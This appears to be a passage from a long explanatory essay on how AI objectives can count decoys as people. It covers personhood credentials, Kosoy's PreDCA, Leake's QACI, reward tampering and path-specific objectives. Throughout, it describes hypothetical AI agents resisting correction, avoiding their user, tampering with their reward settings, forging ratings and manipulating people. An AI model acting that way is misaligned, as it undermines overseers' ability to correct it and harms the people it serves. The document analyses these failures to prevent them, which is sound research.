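All of these checks examine what someone has submitted. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the person beforehand. A personhood credential is a digital token that lets people show a website that they are human without showing who they are. The proposal relies on the fact that AI can't yet turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

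First, someone applies to an issuer, such as a government or another trusted organization. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person and doesn't already have one of its credentials. It could do this by meeting the applicant, examining their documents or scanning a part of their body, such as the iris.

In one common design, the applicant's phone then creates a secret number, k, and a matching public key. The phone keeps k, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys, allowing only one per person.

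When a website later requires proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the phone holds a secret matching some key on the list without revealing which key. If the list has two million keys, the website's operator learns only that the visitor is one of two million people.

That alone wouldn't stop one person from commenting a thousand times. So the phone also sends a pseudonym, p = F(k, website), where F is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If someone comments twice on the same website, both comments carry the same pseudonym, and the website can reject the second. The person's pseudonym on another website is different, and nobody without k can connect the two, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

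Under this system the student would have needed 7.7 million credentials to send 7.7 million comments.

Few of the systems in use in 2026 come close to this. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says that most research platforms require little proof that a participant is human. Prolific advertises that it checks participants' identity documents, so the platform knows who they are. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is closer to the design. It scans people's irises, gives each person one World ID and uses zero-knowledge proofs. It had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025 but has had trouble with regulators in several countries. In May 2025, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. European Union law requires member states to offer, by the end of 2026, digital identity wallets that will let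 people prove a fact such as their age without giving their name. However, the wallets' main purpose is to prove identity, not to limit each person to one anonymous comment.

### What a credential can't show

A valid credential is evidence that a distinct human enrolled, but the people who count comments or survey answers usually want to know more than that.

| Question | What a valid credential shows |
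|---|---|
| Did a distinct human enrol? | Yes, if the issuer checked properly |
| Is the same human using it now? | Only if something checks again |
| Did that human write this answer? | Nothing |
| Did they form the view freely? | Nothing |

Westwood similarly points out that identity checks can confirm that a human starts a survey but not that a human finishes it. There is some evidence that people use AI after starting a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, since they might have pasted from their own notes. But in a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3 per cent of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that their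 tests may miss people who use AI only for help.

Whether such help is a problem depends on what the researcher is counting. People who ask a chatbot to tidy up an opinion have still expressed that opinion, but if they let the chatbot choose it, they have supplied only a credential. People whom an AI has steered into approving of something, like the misled raters in feedback training, would also have valid credentials.

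### Privacy, exclusion and sale

The most common objection is about privacy. The zero-knowledge proof hides which person is visiting a website, but the issuer still has to know who has enrolled. A leaked list of documents or iris scans could do lasting harm. A government that issued the only credential could also shut critics out of much of the internet by refusing them one or cancelling it. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, public and private, so that people have a choice and no single organization controls access. That reduces the danger from a hostile issuer but creates more lists that could leak.

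A credential also excludes people who have no documents or smartphone, or who can't get to an enrolment office. In a public consultation, this would add a new error to the person test, because it would leave out real people as well as fake ones. US law requires agencies to accept comments from any interested party, and the agencies that GAO examined accept anonymous ones. An agency could avoid the conflict by accepting every comment and reporting separately how many came with credentials. Having several issuers with different requirements would also help. Someone who enrolled with five of them could comment five times, but that is a much smaller problem than one student commenting 7.7 million times.

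The hardest objection to answer is that people can sell or lend their credentials. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. The broadband campaign's contractors already had marketing pages offering gift cards and free trials, and they could have offered the same rewards for the use of a credential. Issuers can make this harder by having the phone check its owner's face or fingerprint each time, or by making credentials expire unless their owners renew them in person. Both measures inconvenience honest users, and neither stops owners who are willing to complete these checks for someone else.

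The best reply is that requiring credentials would make fake comments more expensive. The broadband campaign paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. If borrowing a credential cost $10, the same number of comments would have cost $85 million, and the campaign would probably have settled for far fewer. But changing a close poll could take only 52 borrowed credentials, which would cost $520 at that price. Even a well-run system would therefore leave small samples exposed to anyone who could get those 52 people onto the panel.

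## A proposal to identify the user by what came before the AI

A personhood credential ties its owner to a past event, but the owner can later give it to someone else. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed identifying a person by what they could have done before the AI existed, which they cannot transfer to anyone. If the AI creates a billion contented beings after it starts running, none of them would count as its user, because none of them could have stopped anyone from switching it on.

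An agent is a *precursor* of an AI if it could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The engineer who typed the start command is one, since she could have chosen not to type it. Kosoy called her proposal PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI finds its precursors, works out which of them is its user, and pursues what that user wanted. She revised the proposal and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme.

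PreDCA is a goal defined mathematically, and it can't be run as a program. According to *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, designers might give the AI the definitions as written and let it estimate what they imply.

### A theory in which the AI has a past

Most mathematical models of an AI draw a fixed boundary between the AI and everything else. In these models, the AI's hypotheses are predictions about its own sensors, so they can't describe a time before it had sensors. Kosoy argued on episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that this also makes silly hypotheses look reasonable. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, the hypothesis that physics changes whenever every pixel is black is simple to state in terms of pixels, even though it is a very contrived claim about the universe.

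The precursor test needs an AI that can reason about its own origins, so Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the boundary between the AI and the world. Each hypothesis describes the whole world and the outputs of all programs, and the AI searches that world for places where its own code runs. The AI should expect to see whatever input the code receives there.

To tell whether a world is running a program, the AI supposes that the program gives a different answer and checks whether the world would look different. For example, 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 is a prime number, so a correct program for testing primes returns "true" for it. Suppose the program returned "false" instead. A different word would appear on the screen in a world where a computer is running the program, but a world where nothing is running it would look the same. A person counts as a program too, a very large one that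 takes in sights and sounds and produces speech and movement.

The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possibility a single probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can keep a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the worst case in that range. If a bet pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails, and the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent values the bet at 3 and would prefer a guaranteed 4. Kosoy wants this because the real world is too complicated for any hypothesis an AI could work with to describe it fully. This approach also lets the AI suppose that a program gave a different answer, provided the AI's hypothesis leaves that answer open.

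### Finding agents and what they want

A world runs a vast number of programs, and most of them don't want anything. PreDCA picks out the agents by how good they are at getting something. Take a program G and a *utility function* U, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Now replace G's way of choosing actions with a policy picked at random. The measure of competence is

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G does].

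If half of all random policies do at least as well as G, g is 1. If 1 in 1,024 does, g is 10, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each additional point of g halves the share of random policies that do this well.

By this measure alone, even ordinary objects would count as agents. A table would score very high on the goal of being exactly the table it is, because hardly any random policy would do as well. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three accounts of what a woman wanted when she made tea in a blue mug.

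| What she might want | Random policies that do as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cup of tea | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | 12 | **18** |
| A cup of tea in the blue mug | 1 in 2³² | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| To make exactly the movements she made | 1 in 2²⁰⁰ | 200 | 205 | −5 |

The probability of each account is proportional to 2^(g − K). Wanting tea is therefore 2³ = 8 times as likely as wanting tea in the blue mug, and about eight million times as likely as wanting to make those exact movements. The same number measures how much of an agent a program is. If many programs could have produced the same behaviour, the AI picks the one with the highest score.

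This method has an advantage over ratings because it relies on what people do instead of what they say they approve of. But it works best on those who least need help. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an AI could presumably infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only as g, the measure of the agent's competence, grows without limit, and an agent that competent has nothing to gain from an assistant. People are far less competent than that, so their behaviour fits several accounts of what they want.

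Even a perfect agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its utility function. Kosoy had conjectured that it would do so almost completely. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the function for situations the agent never reaches, and she agreed that this refuted the conjecture as she had stated it. A human user never reaches most of the situations a powerful AI could bring about. The woman's behaviour in her kitchen, for example, doesn't show what she would want done with a galaxy. The penalty for complexity would favour the simplest account of her preferences, which might not be the correct one.

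### Picking one user out of many precursors

Too many agents could have prevented any given AI, including the engineer's grandmother, by not having children. Kosoy noticed that her first version, which combined the wants of all the human precursors, might include every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. She has since focused on a single user and leaves groups of users for the reader to work out.

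She narrows the candidates by how closely each is causally connected to the AI. If the AI displays one of eight symbols at random, four letters and four digits, a user at the screen learns 3 bits about what the AI did. A colleague across the room who can only tell letters from digits learns 1 bit, and a stranger elsewhere learns nothing. A similar calculation in the other direction measures how much the AI's camera and keyboard reveal about each person's actions. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with its user, who reads everything it displays while it watches through the camera. During those first moments, no other agent affects the AI and is affected by it as directly as the user.

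In the later version, any agent whose loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards every hypothesis that has no user or more than one. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to make sure no other agents were in the room, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's invention merges him with an insect. If the AI counted a fly in the room as a second user, it would have to discard the true account of its own origins.

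The AI also filters candidates by competence, keeping only those whose g falls in the range expected of humans. This should exclude both very simple agents and superintelligent ones. The table shows how some candidates do on all three tests.

| Candidate | Could have prevented the AI | In a tight loop with it at the start | Human range of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at the keyboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
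| Colleague in the next room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineer's grandmother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contented being the AI makes later | No | No | Possibly |
| Superintelligence that shares the user's room | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these tests depends on whether the candidate has a face or talks like a person. Kosoy's first version did include a rough classifier for humans, based partly on neuroscience, which would have brought back the problems of Hibbard's recognizer. She now thinks the AI could do without the classifier.

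The competence filter may be less reliable than it looks. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a short program can be a very powerful optimizer if it has enough time to run. Choosing policies at random, weighted towards short programs, would produce it fairly often, so its g would be low, and a superintelligence's g might fall within the human range. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and that a realistic measure would have to account for computing time.

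### Why the AI can't make itself an easier user

Whether a contented being exists depends on what the AI does, so the being could not have prevented the AI and can't be a precursor. Closeness alone would not exclude it, because an AI could build a being with a direct connection to all of the AI's outputs and sensors, putting it in a tighter loop with the AI than any human could be. Kosoy keeps the precursor test because, without the test, the AI could create a new agent and make that agent the nominal user.

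Changes to the real user don't count either. *PreDCA* defines the user as an "instant-agent", the person as they were just before the AI started. If the AI later flatters or drugs them into liking whatever it does, their new opinion doesn't affect the score. This case is the bottom row of the table in the example with 100 dissatisfied people, where altering everyone scored zero.

The AI tries to work out the program that person was running, which includes how they would have responded to things they never encountered, so it doesn't have to rely only on what they had done by then. If the user would have changed their mind after hearing a good argument, the AI is meant to learn that disposition too. Fixing a standard in the past still has its general drawbacks.

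The AI may also change the user if the person they were at startup wanted that, or cared more about something that required it, though it gains nothing from the change itself. So it would keep refusing Alice fast food, and it could push Parfit's would-be poet into poetry.

### A decoy in the past

An AI can't change its past, but it could have false beliefs about that past. If it came to believe that beings outside our universe had created it inside a simulation, it would regard those beings as its precursors and might try to satisfy them instead of its user.

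Paul Christiano described how an AI might reach such a belief, and Kosoy explained the argument to Filan. An AI with a boundary between itself and the world needs a rule for translating physics into pixels, and such a rule is long and arbitrary. Intelligent beings in another universe with simpler laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate our AI and write the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain particles. The AI could then explain what it sees as coming from either our universe or the simulation. If the simulation takes 100 fewer bits to describe, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about a million trillion trillion times.

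The beings can then make the AI expect whatever they like, as long as the predictions hold until it has done something irreversible. For example, they might make it expect a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a program they chose. That program would be in charge before the AI could learn that the prediction was false.

Kosoy admits that the argument sounds absurd at first, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument doesn't require the beings to exist, only that the AI find the hypothesis simpler than the truth. It also shows a general weakness in defining a person by causal history, since somebody has to establish what that history was.

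Her main defence is the theory itself. A physicalist AI describes the world from no particular position, so it doesn't need a long rule for translating physics into pixels, and the simulation loses that advantage. She supports this with an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. The AI watches its user closely, so a convincing simulation of the AI's surroundings must also contain the user. The user, reasoning the same way, should then find the simulation as plausible as the AI does. If both reject the simulation, it does no harm, and if both accept it, the AI still serves the user, who is in the simulation too.

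The proposal is elegant, but it depends on the user reasoning like a physicalist agent, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether people do. The user's starting beliefs must also be close enough to the AI's. Differences matter little if evidence can correct them in time, but some mistakes are irreversible.

### What a critic asked, and what Kosoy answered

A critic who had summarized the proposal doubted that it could exclude every attack. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and ruling out the bad ones might be as hard as the original problem of finding a safe AI. Kosoy answered that a large number of possible attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. Cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack, given certain assumptions, and she hopes to prove something similar for her proposal.

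The critic then suggested that the simulators could adjust details of the simulated world to put themselves in a tighter loop with the AI than the user. Kosoy replied that they can't loosen the user's loop, because the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's responses. The simulators could at most become a second user, and the AI would discard a hypothesis with two users. Adding a microscopic delay to the user's responses would not help them, since the user's loop would still be tight enough to count.

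She was more concerned about a simulation that contained only a rough sketch of the user, detailed enough to fool the AI but not to count as an agent. Then the simulators might be the only user left. One remedy she suggests is to let rough sketches count as users. That would restore the tie, but it would also lower the standard for being a person, making it easier for a facsimile to pass as one.

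The critic also objects to the test for which programs the world is running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for proof that the theory has none. Only one can succeed, so their answers are linked. If the world is running only the first, supposing that the second gave a different answer would also change the world, and the AI would conclude that both are running. The test therefore seems to detect which answers the world contains information about, not which programs it runs.

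This could matter a great deal for telling people from imitations. The critic imagined a program that simulates a human in a room, gives the human an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and reports whether the human screamed. A plain search for the contradiction gives equivalent information, so the critic asked whether the AI would think that a suffering human exists wherever someone runs the search. Kosoy said no, because a human in a room produces many other outputs, such as everything they do before the shock, and the world would have to contain those as well. This answers the example well, and it implies that a program can't pass for a person by giving the right answer to one question, or even to a long survey, unless it also reproduces the rest of what goes on in a person.

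### Missing and forged evidence

An AI whose goal is high ratings has a reason to forge them. PreDCA removes that reason, because destroying the records of who started the AI would not change who started it, and would make it harder for the AI to work out what that person wanted. The user's brain is probably the best record, so the AI has some reason not to damage it, at least until it has learned what it needs.

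Other people might still plant evidence. A thief could alter the stolen computer's logs to suggest that he had been using it all along. The definition would still refer to the real user, but the AI would serve the thief.

Kosoy considers the extreme case in which someone runs a copy of the AI with invented memories. If the AI had to allow for this in every decision, it could never learn anything, because any memory might be false. In her formal theory, the AI therefore plans only for situations that follow an unbroken sequence of observations and of actions it would really have taken. It treats the actions of a copy with false memories as outside its control. This lets the AI learn, but it doesn't protect against what the copy might do.

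When the evidence is incomplete, several hypotheses about the user will remain, and the AI has to combine them. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its user is Ann, who would score a garden at 1, and 10 per cent sure that it is Ben, who would score a fence at 100. The expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the garden and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the fence, so the AI builds the fence. But the units are arbitrary, as in Armstrong's example. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the garden scores 0.9 and the fence 0.1, so the AI chooses the garden. An AI that can't manufacture an easily pleased user might still give too much weight to an imaginary one, unless the designers choose the scales well. Kosoy has suggested putting the scores on a common scale, using a voting rule to combine the hypotheses, or having the possible users bargain.

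### Substitutes for what the user wants

PreDCA protects the identity of the person the AI serves, but not everything that person cares about. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, goals refer to which programs are running and what they output, so a thing and a perfect simulation of it are equally good. If the user wants their children to be happy, happy simulated children might satisfy that goal. A user who cares about the difference has a preference that the theory can't express. Kosoy told Filan that people may find this objectionable, or may find it liberating because it also removes the worry that we might be in a simulation.

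The theory also counts running the same program twice with the same inputs as no more than running it once. An AI therefore gains no more from making a million identical contented beings than from making one, although it could make them slightly different. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two computers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less obvious whether one computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors is running one copy or two.

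The strangest restriction is what Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. A physicalist agent can be pleased that a program is running but can never prefer that it not run. The agent can't rule out that the program is running somewhere in the finer details of physics, and since it plans for the worst case, it must assume that any program it dislikes is already running. In Filan's example, the agent can't welcome a program that is a happy man and also object to one that is a person who wishes they didn't exist.

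Nearly everyone wants some suffering to stop, so this is a serious defect in a theory meant to represent what people want. Kosoy later called it by far the biggest problem with the framework and outlined a possible solution.

### Kosoy's own doubts

One of the three weaknesses Kosoy listed when she first proposed PreDCA was the classifier, which she has since come to think unnecessary. Another was that the definition of a precursor might have major holes, and she had already found one. To check whether the engineer could have prevented the AI, the AI supposes that the engineer acted differently. If its hypothesis says for certain that the engineer built the AI, this contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to examine. The definition can therefore fail in the clearest cases. Kosoy suggested including vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave open what the engineer did.

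The remaining weakness is that a confident AI would not accept correction. Once it was sure it had identified its user, it would defer to people only as far as that user's inferred wants required. If it had picked the wrong person, or misjudged what the right person wanted, it would resist attempts to fix the mistake. Kosoy doubts that correctability is a clear enough idea to build on, but she thinks that better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would help and that weaker safeguards against catastrophic mistakes may be feasible.

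PreDCA also assumes that developers can give an AI a goal of their choosing. Mink's makers could not, because training gave it goals of its own. When another forum user raised a version of this worry, Kosoy answered that her AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least very probably, arrives at the right hypothesis. Nobody has such an algorithm for a world as complicated as ours. She believes deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, also has mathematical guarantees, but nobody yet knows what they are.

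### Recording an event instead of identifying an agent

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, took up the idea of referring to the past but doubted that Kosoy's mathematics would capture the right part of a user's mind. Leake's alternative is called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI). The AI first generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to the user's computer. The user reads it, thinks for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

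The AI might estimate, in as much detail as it needs, what the user would have answered if the question had been "What utility function represents human values?" It would then estimate what the same user, on the same day, would have answered if given that answer instead and asked to improve it. It would repeat this, without actually asking any of the questions, until an estimated answer began with an agreed phrase showing that the work was finished.

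QACI doesn't need a measure of competence or a theory of what makes something an agent, because the user can state what they want. As in PreDCA, later beings and later changes to the user are irrelevant, because the day is already over. But the user has to state their values correctly. If each imagined day has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious mistake that later days don't catch, the chance of completing 1,000 days without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

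The AI must also find the two files in its description of the world. The question is long and random, so it is very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance, though anybody could copy it later. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes considering many ways of dividing the world into the file and everything else, so that the AI can swap in another question. Most of these divisions would produce garbage in other imagined worlds. The hope is that the ones that work for both the question and the answer will work often enough to outweigh the rest.

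That hope faces the same difficulty as the two rules for smiles. A single recorded exchange is only one example, even if both files are enormous, so many ways of interpreting the world could agree on the question and answer that occurred and disagree about every other question.

### Where the two proposals stand

In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote QACI out as mathematics and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. In 2023, Leake announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit, calling QACI its foremost agenda and predicting significant progress within "months to years". The formal goal was half of the plan. The other half was to design an AI that could take such a goal and pursue it, which PreDCA also lacks. It is unclear how far Orthogonal has taken QACI since then.

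Kosoy's proposal, now called Physicalist Superimitation, has become a possible application of a larger theory. In 2023 she described it as an informal model, to be followed by a simplified mathematical version, then a more realistic one, and finally a working system. Her later publications, listed up to April 2025 on her forum profile, are about the underlying theory of learning and decision-making. Her undated grant request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach" among the uses of that theory. The request raised no money, but ALTER (2026), the Israeli organization that handles her salary, reports that her group is still making progress on its research and has funding until about the end of 2027.

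## What a reliable test for persons would require

PreDCA excludes every being the AI makes after it starts, but a thief with forged logs could still pass as its user. Decoys passed the test in a different way in each of the seven cases.

| Case | What the objective counts | What got in | Who put it there | What would have kept it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rewarded by smiles | Happy faces and voices | Mannequins, molecular smiley faces | The AI | Rejecting things that only resemble people |
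| Mink | Delight from a conversation partner | Artificial partners | The AI | Caring about particular people |
| Persuaded raters | Ratings | Approval from misled or flattered people | Training, without a plan | Counting only judgements the AI has not steered |
| Simulated users | Success in practice conversations | Language models | The developers | Checking the results with real people |
| People altered or made to be content | Satisfied people | Altered people, contented beings | The AI | No gain from changing people or who counts, and a real penalty for losing the originals |
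| Public comments and surveys | Comments and answers | Invented people, borrowed names | Marketing firms, a student, researchers | Tying each response to one particular person |
| PreDCA | The wants of someone who could have prevented the AI | A thief, imagined simulators | The thief, or the AI's own false beliefs | Sound evidence about the past |

### Six requirements and their costs

A reliable test for persons must reject things that only resemble people, but a stricter test also rejects more real people. Only 2.4 per cent of people surveyed in person failed the tests that Zhang and colleagues chose to detect AI survey agents. At that rate, a test given to all eight billion people would reject 192 million of them.

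The goal must also refer to particular people and not to a role that anyone can fill. "User", "customer" and "conversation partner" are roles, and Mink's artificial partners fill the last role better than people do. Hibbard said software could already recognize particular faces in 2006, but that isn't enough, because a copy of the face passes too. Designers would need some record of who the people are, such as a personhood credential, but records can leak, go missing or end up with someone else.

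The AI should gain nothing by changing who qualifies as a person. In the example with 100 dissatisfied people, an AI that maximized total satisfaction made 1,000 beings because each one added a point. Meeting this requirement makes the others somewhat less critical, since a test with mistakes does much less harm if the AI has no reason to look for them.

A reliable test should count only judgements that the AI has not steered. This rule excludes the judgements of flattered raters and of Alice, who ends up content with her fast food. It also excludes some judgements worth having, because steering can improve a person's judgement, as good teaching does.

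A reliable test has to lower the score when someone who was there at the start dies. Giving the dead a score of 0 doesn't do this if dissatisfied people also score 0. A very large penalty for death could lead an AI to try to prevent every death, even by keeping a dying patient on a ventilator against the patient's wishes.

The test also has to admit babies, and it has to let people grow up and change their minds.

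### Fixed lists and new people

Most of these requirements are easiest to meet with a record made once and never updated. Designers could list everyone alive when the AI starts and what each person wants, and the AI could then neither add people nor edit their wishes. But if someone had done this in 1900, the AI would now have nobody left to serve, and the recorded wishes would date from a time when almost no country let women vote in national elections.

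Better drafting would not remove the conflict. If later events can add someone to the list, an AI that can affect those events can affect the list. It would affect births just by building houses or treating infertility. Likewise, if a conversation can change someone's recorded wishes, the AI may have a reason to cause that conversation.

One compromise is the "natural shifts" objective, one of several that Carroll and colleagues compare. It scores outcomes by the preferences people would have developed if the AI had done nothing. People can then grow without the AI gaining anything by steering them away from that path. But the objective ignores any improvement that the AI itself could have helped with, which is the main point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It would also still push Parfit's would-be poet into poetry, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

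The same idea works badly for births. Almost anything a powerful AI does will affect who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations almost none of the people who would have been born without the AI will exist. The AI would be serving people who were never born and giving no weight to the real children.

A looser rule could admit any child born to someone already on the list. But then the AI could raise its score by encouraging births, especially of children likely to be easy to please. The rule is safe only if the AI gains nothing from exploiting it, and researchers have tried to define that condition exactly.

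### An AI that chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In its example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child scores 10 with that goal and 1 with medicine.

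A reward-learning process is a rule that turns an agent's past actions and observations into a goal, or into probabilities for several goals. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the goal and the agent's observations only reveal it. The rule about asking a parent can be either, depending on what the child believes beforehand.

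| What the child believes | What asking does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Gives a 50 per cent chance of each career, whichever parent the child asks | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Lets the child pick the career | Riggable |

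With the beliefs in the bottom row, the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her lost it a point, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child would be giving up a point for an answer it already knew, which is a waste whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of waste if someone relabels its goals suitably.

A process of the kind in the middle row can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the pieces, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The chance that its goal will be for white to win is still one half, so it hasn't rigged anything in the technical sense. But it will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose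 is much easier than winning.

An AI that can choose which of several candidates to treat as its user is in the child's position. It may also prefer not to ask at all. In one of the paper's simulations, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". But its goal counted as half banker and half doctor until it asked, so it avoided both parents and went straight for the money. Its nominal score was 4.9, and its score was −0.1 under the goal it would have learned from either parent. An AI might similarly avoid finding out whether a kind of being that lets it score highly is really a person.

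As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing an AI's goal on what would have happened without the AI. An AI that must follow whatever instructions are in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on. In the simulation, an agent whose goal was set by what the mother would have said went straight for the stethoscope.

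An uninfluenceable learning process requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants the AI to accept changes of mind. The agent also needs definitions of "parent" and "asking". If it mistakes a mannequin for the mother it is supposed to ask, an uninfluenceable process only prevents it from influencing what it learns from the mannequin.

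### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Designers can look for some of these incentives before they build anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decision as a square, its score as a diamond and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. For a recommender system scored on clicks, one path through the diagram is:

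posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, since people click on posts they already like. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can change its score by controlling that thing. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is possible only if a path runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the score. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions, so the recommender may score higher by showing posts that make people angry and easier to predict.

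Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the score, but finding posts that suit the original user still does. If the model were trained on people who had already been scrolling for an hour, its predictions could reflect opinions the recommender had changed. To keep the predictions about the original user, the researchers suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post when someone sees that post alone.

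The same kind of diagram can represent a person test:

AI's actions → who passes the test → approval counted

Counting only people who passed the test before the AI acted breaks the first link. PreDCA does this by looking for its user in the AI's past. But this restriction also brings back the problem of the fixed list.

The diagrams are only as accurate as the designer's knowledge of what causes what, and they don't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) add in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

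That paper also examines what happens when people want to correct an AI's goal. In its example, an agent moves around a grid collecting rocks or diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial goal rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the goal, and the agent can also change the settings itself.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
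| Judges the future by its present goal and expects corrections to change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present goal and plans as if no correction will come | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |

The design in the bottom row is a promising way to let people change their minds. The agent follows a new goal once the goal changes, but has no reason to cause or prevent the change beforehand. The agent would still need a way to tell whose corrections to accept, since a decoy at the controls could change the settings as easily as the user could.

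Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI whose goal is based on what would have happened without it may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in that imagined world. The AI also has a reason to learn more about what people would have said there, and might interrogate them forcefully to find out.

### Ignoring effects that run through people

Replacing real clicks with predicted ones is a special case of a more general method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's preferences are an example. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't run through the delicate part. To calculate the score, the agent assumes the delicate part develops as it would have under some default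 action.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns only 1 point because it takes more time. The short path earns 10, but only if the person is out of the way, so an ordinary agent pushes them into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still blocking the short path. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

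If the person ends up in the river by accident, the same agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what designers want, because the agent can adapt to events without having a reason to cause them. But it's worrying if the delicate part of the world is who counts as a person. An AI that gains nothing from changing who counts has no reason to replace people, but it also has no reason to pull them out of the river. Under this objective, the AI ignores whether people are still there, so it doesn't treat losing them as a loss. Designers would have to protect people separately, perhaps with a rule against actions that endanger them.

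*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these incentives to intention by showing that, under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. Cutting the path that runs through replacing people therefore rules out the agent replacing them intentionally, but it can still replace them as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues tested for side effects with a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. The researchers call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. Human survival may not be stable in this sense, because an AI could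 build over farmland even if it gained nothing from there being fewer humans.

Designers must also choose the default action and decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral choice. They may have to measure private things such as beliefs. When the agent takes more than one step, ordinary experiments generally can't isolate the effects along the chosen paths, so the agent has to estimate them by simulation or with further assumptions.

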